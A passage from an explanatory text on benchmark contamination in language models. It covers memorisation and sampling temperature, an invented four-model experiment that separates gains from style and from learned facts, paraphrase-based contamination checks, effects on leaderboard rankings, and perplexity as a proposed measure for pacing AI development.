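Accuracy also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable token. At 0 decoding is greedy, meaning the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. At low temperatures and with many copies, solution length made almost no difference. An evaluator who always uses greedy decoding is therefore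 testing under the conditions that most favour recitation.

Later training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, as in *Hubble*. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies and raised it for models that had seen more, apparently because those models forgot some of the memorised solutions. If a test score drops after fine-tuning, the earlier score may therefore have depended on memory.

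### Which tests are easiest to pass from memory

Multiple-choice tests require the least memorisation, because a weak memory of the question may be enough for the model to favour the right option. Questions with a short fixed answer, such as a date, require more, but the model still has to produce only a few tokens.

Tests that require a long written solution are harder to pass by recitation, but this depends on the marking. Schaeffer and colleagues marked only the final answer, which in many MATH problems is a single number. A model that had memorised that number could in principle get the mark despite faulty working. Marking the working as well removes this shortcut. Programming tests leave even more room for memory to help, because any program that gives the right outputs passes, and a model can write one from a remembered method without recalling a line of the original.

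However, length protects a test only against verbatim memorisation. Yang and colleagues' models had never trained on the original wording of GSM-8K or HumanEval, but they still wrote answers that passed. Questions written after the training data was collected give more protection against reworded contamination, and Yang and colleagues recommend using each exam only once. New questions protect less if they follow the same pattern as the old ones. For example, training on half of MuSR raised models' scores on the unseen half by 10 points or more.

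## What a test score shows after rewording

Suppose a model trained on a reworded gazetteer correctly answers 57 per cent of a set of four-option questions about the bridges in it. Some of those right answers are guesses, some come from familiarity with how the gazetteer is written, and some come from facts the model learned about the bridges. One score cannot separate these sources, but an experimenter can do so by training several models that differ only in their training text and comparing their scores.

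### A design with four models

The experimenter invents 2,000 bridges and writes a gazetteer entry for each. A program rewords every entry. The experimenter then picks 1,000 bridges at random as the subject of the tests and continues the pretraining of one base model in four ways:

| Model | Added text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Originals | The original entries for the 1,000 test bridges |
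| Rewordings | The reworded entries for the same bridges |
| Style control | The reworded entries for the other 1,000 bridges |

All four models train on the same number of tokens, with ordinary web text making up the difference for the baseline. The other three get their added text at the same stage and the same number of times. Each model then takes four tests on the 1,000 test bridges, with one item per bridge. The last three tests are multiple choice with four options. All the scores below are invented:

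| Test | Baseline | Originals | Rewordings | Style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the original entry | 0% | 35% | 1% | 0% |
| Question in the original wording | 27% | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| Freshly worded question | 27% | 50% | 57% | 31% |
| Inference question | 26% | 33% | 38% | 29% |

The two middle rows give three results, in percentage points:

- gain from style = 31 − 27 = 4
- gain from content = 57 − 31 = 26
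- advantage owed to wording = (80 − 50) − (58 − 57) = 29

The style control was trained on no text about the test bridges, so its 4-point lead over the baseline must come from something else, such as learning the decades in which the gazetteer's bridges tend to open. The model trained on rewordings was exposed to the same style and also to the facts, which account for the other 26 points of its lead. If we compared it only with the baseline, we would attribute all 30 points to the facts. That error is small here, but in FictionalQA we would have misattributed nearly the whole gain, as the held-out events showed.

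The model trained on the originals drops 30 points when the questions stop using the original wording. Some of that drop could be because the new questions are harder. The model trained on rewordings provides a check, since it learned many of the facts without being trained on the original wording, and it drops only 1 point. The baseline would be a poor check because it scores no better than guessing on both versions, so its score would barely change even if the new questions were much harder.

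An experimenter who used only the original-wording questions would see a score of 80 for the original entries and 58 for the reworded ones, and would conclude that the original entries teach more. On the fresh questions, training on the reworded entries gives the higher score. The choice of test similarly reversed the order for Lee and colleagues.

A gain of 26 points does not mean that the model learned 26 per cent of the facts. Suppose it answers correctly whenever it knows the fact, and otherwise does as well as the style control. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

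57 = 100k + 31(1 − k), so k = 26/69, or about 38 per cent.

By the same calculation, the model trained on the originals can use about 28 per cent of the facts (19/69) when the question is newly worded, provided the original entries taught it as much about style.

With 1,000 questions, if the scores are independent, the standard error is about 2 points for each of the gains from style and content, and about 3 points for the wording advantage. The 4-point style gain is therefore only just distinguishable from zero. Results also vary between training runs, so each condition needs several runs.

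### A similar experiment

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, ran a similar experiment with fine-tuning and arithmetic questions. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, in four ways: on unrelated instructions, on arithmetic practice that shared no question with the test, on that practice plus 60 of the 120 test questions in their published wording, and on that practice plus new wordings of the same 60. They repeated every condition with ten random seeds. They measured each model's accuracy on the published wording minus its accuracy on two new wordings of the same questions.

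Compared with arithmetic practice alone, training on the published wording raised this gap by 2.0 points in SmolLM2 (95 per cent interval 0.6 to 3.4) and 4.3 points in Qwen (−1.8 to 10.4). Training on the new wordings did not raise it in either model. These results are in the direction expected from the four-model design, but only the SmolLM2 result is clear. Among Qwen models trained on unrelated instructions, the gap had a standard deviation of 6.1 points across seeds, which is larger than the 4.3-point increase.

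The gap was also about as large for the 60 questions the models had not trained on as for the 60 they had. Opoku and Banahene conclude that the models had become used to the published style of the whole set. This exposes a weakness in the four-model design, which controls only for familiarity with the reworded style. Part of the 29-point wording advantage could come from familiarity with the original gazetteer's phrasing in general. Training a fifth model on the original entries for the other 1,000 bridges would show how large that part is.

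### How the calculation can go wrong

The calculations assume that the rewordings contain the same facts as the originals. If the rewriter changes 1931 to 1913, a model that learns the reworded entry perfectly will get the question wrong, and the measured gain from content will be too small. If the rewriter makes an entry more explicit, say by adding that no timber remained in 1932, the inference score will be too high. The experimenter can check the rewordings against a list of facts and drop any question whose answer was changed or given away, but must drop it for all four models.

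Copies of the original wording that remain in the training data cause a different error. Suppose the rewriter left many of the original phrases in place, and the model trained on rewordings therefore scored 70 on the original-wording questions instead of 58. The measured wording advantage would be (80 − 50) − (70 − 57) = 17 points rather than 29, although the model trained on the originals had not changed. If other web pages in the training data quoted the original entries, all four models would have trained on those quotations, so the baseline's score would rise and the differences between the models would shrink.

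The fresh questions must also avoid the phrasing of the rewordings the model was trained on. If the same program wrote both, they may share phrases. Suppose 6 of the 57 points came from shared phrases. The true gain from content would be 51 − 31 = 20, and the true wording advantage would be (80 − 50) − (58 − 51) = 23, so the shared phrases would have inflated both by 6 points. The safest approach is for people to write the questions from the list of facts before the rewording starts. Using a model from another developer is cheaper, though it may phrase some things the same way as the rewriter.

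The other 1,000 bridges must be factually unrelated to the test bridges but like them in every other way. If Ruth Pickard built bridges in both halves of the gazetteer, for example, the style control has learned something about the test bridges. Its score would be too high, and some of the gain from content would be counted as a gain from style.

### What a high score supports

| Test | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
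|---|---|---|
| Prefix completion, scored against matched controls | Stored wording | Whether the model can use the facts |
| Question in the original wording | A stored fact, or only stored wording | Whether the model can recall the fact from another prompt |
| Freshly worded question | A usable fact | Whether the model can reason with it |
| Inference question whose answer no training text states | A new inference from stored facts | Whether the model can do the same in another subject |
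| A different task, with new facts in the prompt | A transferable skill | How far the skill extends |

"High" here means high compared with the right control. For questions about the bridges, that is the style control, and for prefix completion it is text that the model cannot have seen. Some testers also count a near-copy of the true ending as a pass. Cooper and colleagues point out that a pass under this rule shows only that the model memorised the passage or something close to it.

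A low score on inference questions may mean that the model lacks the facts or that it can't combine them. Asking the same questions with the facts in the prompt helps separate the two. If the model then answers correctly, it can make the inference but has trouble recalling the facts or using them from memory. The experimenter can also look only at bridges for which the model answered the underlying factual questions correctly. In the invented scores, the inference gain over the style control is 38 − 29 = 9 points, about a third of the gain on fresh questions, so a model with those scores could state many more facts than it could reason from.

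A high inference score needs to be checked against the training text. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies the ways test material reaches a model, recommends questions that no single source answers, so that a model has to combine sources. Searching the training text for words it shares with a question will not show whether the question meets that standard.

None of the four tests in the design measures a transferable skill. A model could answer every question about the order of events at the Ansley Bridge and still be no better at working out the order of events in a court case. A test of transfer would need cases from outside the gazetteer, with the facts supplied in the prompt. To show transfer, the model trained on rewordings would have to beat the style control as well as the baseline, because training on any well-organised text might help a little.

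### Changing the questions instead

Few evaluators can train four models. Most have one finished model and can change only the questions, by rewording them or writing new ones of the same kind. GSM1k, an early example from 2024, is a set of new school arithmetic problems that match GSM-8K in style and difficulty. According to Opoku and Banahene's summary, accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent for some model families and hardly at all for others. GSM-Symbolic, from the same year, turned GSM-8K problems into templates so that a program could change the names and numbers.

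A drop in the score after such a change has at least two possible causes. Opoku and Banahene write this as

observed gap = effect of exposure + gap that the change would cause anyway

Rewording a test can lower scores substantially even without memorisation. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) paraphrased HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest ending to a passage. Clean models lost about 21 points because the paraphrases made the endings harder to tell apart. An evaluator who took the raw drop as a sign of memorisation would have wrongly concluded that even the clean models had memorised the test.

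Rewriting can also make questions easier. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), rewritten questions raised accuracy by an average of 13 points. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports accuracy both rising and falling, and concludes that what looks like contamination may partly be sensitivity to phrasing. The size of the change in wording barely predicts the effect. In *RePro: Proof-Verified Benchmark Rewriting* (2026), which is unrelated to Yu and Xiong's *RePro*, changes in the length, surface wording and numbers of mathematics problems had almost no correlation with the fall in accuracy.

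A drop in score after rewording is hard to interpret without a control. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on reworded versions of about 100 MMLU questions and found an average drop of 5.1 points, or 7.0 points when the questions referred to their subjects indirectly. But GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, and with so few questions a single model's score has a standard error of up to 5 points. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29 per cent on the original questions, close to guessing, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The study also does not show how a model that had never seen the questions would have done.

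Xiao and Cheng control for difficulty by subtracting a clean model's gap. Opoku and Banahene instead write private questions, reword them in the same way and measure the gap on those. If a model's score drops 12 points on the public questions and 5 on the private ones, the estimated effect of exposure is 7 points. This estimate assumes that rewording changes the difficulty of both sets equally. If the two changes could differ by up to 4 points, the effect is between 3 and 11 points, ignoring sampling error.

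### Why a reworded question does not remove the memory

Controlling for difficulty doesn't solve the larger problem that a reworded question has the same answer. If a model learned "1931" from a leaked answer key, it may give that answer however the tester phrases the question.

Opoku and Banahene measured how much of the advantage from training on test questions carries over to paraphrases. They fine-tuned four models from different families on the published wording of 100 GSM-8K questions, using four random seeds for each model. Compared with questions the models had not trained on, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore detect only the remaining 6 points. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76 per cent of the effect, with an interval from 50 to 113 per cent.

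The same researchers had also audited five open models by comparing their scores on published and reworded questions, and found no advantage that suggested exposure. Given the later experiment, that result is weak evidence that the models were uncontaminated. The audit's rule for claiming contamination would also have detected a planted 10-point advantage only 5 to 11 per cent of the time.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of changing questions on ten models and five benchmarks. They scored each method on two measures, both calculated question by question:

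- fidelity = the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the change
- resistance = the share of changed questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original test

Comparing results question by question is a stricter check than comparing total scores. A model could get only the first two questions right in the original test and only the last two right in the changed one. Its total would be the same even though the tests had measured different things.

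Resistance is the share of questions whose result stays the same after contamination. No method of altering the questions gave significantly higher resistance than leaving them unchanged on every one of the five benchmarks. On GSM-8K, light contamination changed the result on about a quarter of the questions (a resistance of 0.748), and replacing words with synonyms gave the same figure. The measure counts every change, whatever its cause, so some of those changes may reflect useful practice at arithmetic.

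Stronger changes helped more but made the test less like the original. When Sun and colleagues had a model write new questions that test recall of the same ideas, resistance rose to about 0.97 on both benchmarks where they tried it, but fidelity fell to 0.66 on MMLU. One method that combined several edits turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, so the original answer was no longer correct. Another turned a request for the products of a chemical reaction into a much harder question comparing several reactions.

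Translation into Chinese raised resistance on the RepliQA benchmark from 0.71 to 0.97 under light contamination, while fidelity stayed at 0.96. The high fidelity is probably less impressive than it looks, because RepliQA's questions are about invented entities, and a clean model is likely to fail them in any language. Translation brought no such benefit on MMLU or GSM-8K.

### When memorisation changes the ranking

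Xiao and Cheng ask whether contamination changes which model ranks first. They analysed published results for 47 public models and for 74 Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated or trained on legitimate data. Models trained on the test questions scored higher on the original wording than on the reworded version, by 18.7 points more than a clean model did. For models trained only on a benchmark's legitimate training set, the gap was 1.2 points smaller than the clean model's, but this control included only two models.

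For the public models, rankings based on original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores but rarely reorders the models. But if paraphrased questions preserve most of the benefit of a leak, as Opoku and Banahene found, then the paraphrased ranking is also contaminated, and the two rankings would agree closely whether or not contamination had reordered the models. A ranking on newly written questions is a better check. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.972 overall but only 0.862 on HellaSwag. Xiao and Cheng attribute the lower overall figure to noise from using different questions. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.972 leaves more room for reordering than 0.997 does.

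Their method also missed models trained on the paraphrased test. Those models scored 9.1 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, while the usual warning sign is a higher score on the originals. They also scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions, which revealed that they had been trained on the test. A reworded corpus may contain reworded test items, so evaluators should include newly written questions when testing a model trained on one.

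Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, leave the questions alone and change how strongly a model memorises. They train otherwise identical models with the loss

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss divides the model's raw scores for each token by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. It heavily penalises a model for scoring a wrong token above the correct one. Raising α from 0 to 1 increases the pressure to memorise. The researchers added 50 questions from each of five benchmarks to the training data and held out 950.

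As α rose, accuracy on the 50 seen questions improved for every combination of model and benchmark, while accuracy on the unseen ones hardly changed. For GPT-2 Small on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the fitted change was about +20 points on seen questions and −0.2 points on unseen ones. A published score can therefore rise substantially without any improvement on new questions. The models met the seen questions in the same wording during training and testing, so the experiment does not distinguish memory for the wording from memory for the answer.

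New questions prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but *Benchmark Contamination* points out that a new test can still be a poor measure of the ability it is named after. For factual knowledge, replacing the questions may be impossible. The Ansley Bridge, for example, has only one opening date, and a question about a different bridge tests a different fact.

### Perplexity as a score

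An evaluator can test a model without asking it questions, by measuring how well it predicts existing text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss when the loss uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was one half.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He also proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He reported log-perplexity, which is the loss itself, on internal OpenAI code that the company had held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.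 If these are natural logarithms, the average probability of the correct token rose from 0.37 for GPT-3.5 to 0.47 for that model.

Pachocki lists four difficulties with perplexity: developers use different test sets and training data, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it does not reflect advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and stressed that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic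 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

Comparing models from different developers also requires a common unit. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer tokens to predict, but each is harder to predict. If one model has a loss of 1.0 per token on a text of 100 tokens and another has 0.8 on the same text cut into 125, both have a total loss of 100 and predict the text equally well. Dividing each total by the number of bytes in the text puts the models on the same scale. Microsoft did not need this step when it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it used OpenAI's tokeniser and test set. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a statement in which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman,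 explains this.

Text that a model has already seen lowers its perplexity, because memorising a passage means giving it an unusually high probability. If a share s of the test tokens comes from memorised text, then

measured loss = (1 − s) × loss on new text + s × loss on memorised text

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.80 on new code and 0.05 on code it has memorised. If 5 per cent of the test is memorised, the measured loss is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.7625. That is close to the 0.76 at which OpenAI's model started solving open problems, even though this model's loss on new code is still 0.80. The 5 per cent is invented, and held-out private code should contain far less memorised text than public web pages, though it can still include standard licences and functions copied from public projects.

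Schaeffer and colleagues found that exposure to test data can lower a model's loss well before it raises accuracy. When a developer shares a test set with competitors to compare results, the test set becomes more likely to enter someone's training data.

Exposure makes a model look more capable than it is. A limit on perplexity would instead give a developer an incentive to make a capable model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be very capable. They think auditors would catch anything so obvious, and that a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily.

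An evaluator can check for exposure by comparing the model's loss on the test text with its loss on similar text written after its training ended. The new text may be harder, so the evaluator also needs a reference model that has seen neither. Suppose the model under test has losses of 0.76 on the old text and 0.84 on the new, and the reference model has 0.90 and 0.92. The tested model's extra advantage on the old text is (0.84 − 0.76) − (0.92 − 0.90) = 0.06. This is the same kind of subtraction as the one for the wording advantage, and it fails in the same way if some difference between the old and new text affects only one of the models.

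Perplexity gaps can also be misread. Zhang and Emami treat a shrinking gap between unseen and seen text as a sign of stronger memorisation, and their gap fell from 5.70 to 0.58 as they raised α. But memorising the seen text should widen the gap, because it lowers perplexity on that text alone, so these figures are not good evidence of memorisation. The gap may have shrunk because their sharpened loss changes how the model spreads its probabilities.

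When a model is trained on rewordings, its loss on the original text depends on both how well it knows the facts and how well it predicts the phrasing. The model may predict "1931" and "Pickard" well because it learned the facts, yet predict the words between them no better than a model that has never read about the bridge. Averaging the loss over all tokens would hide this difference. Scoring the names, dates and other factual details separately from the remaining tokens roughly indicates whether the loss fell because the model learned the facts or the phrasing.
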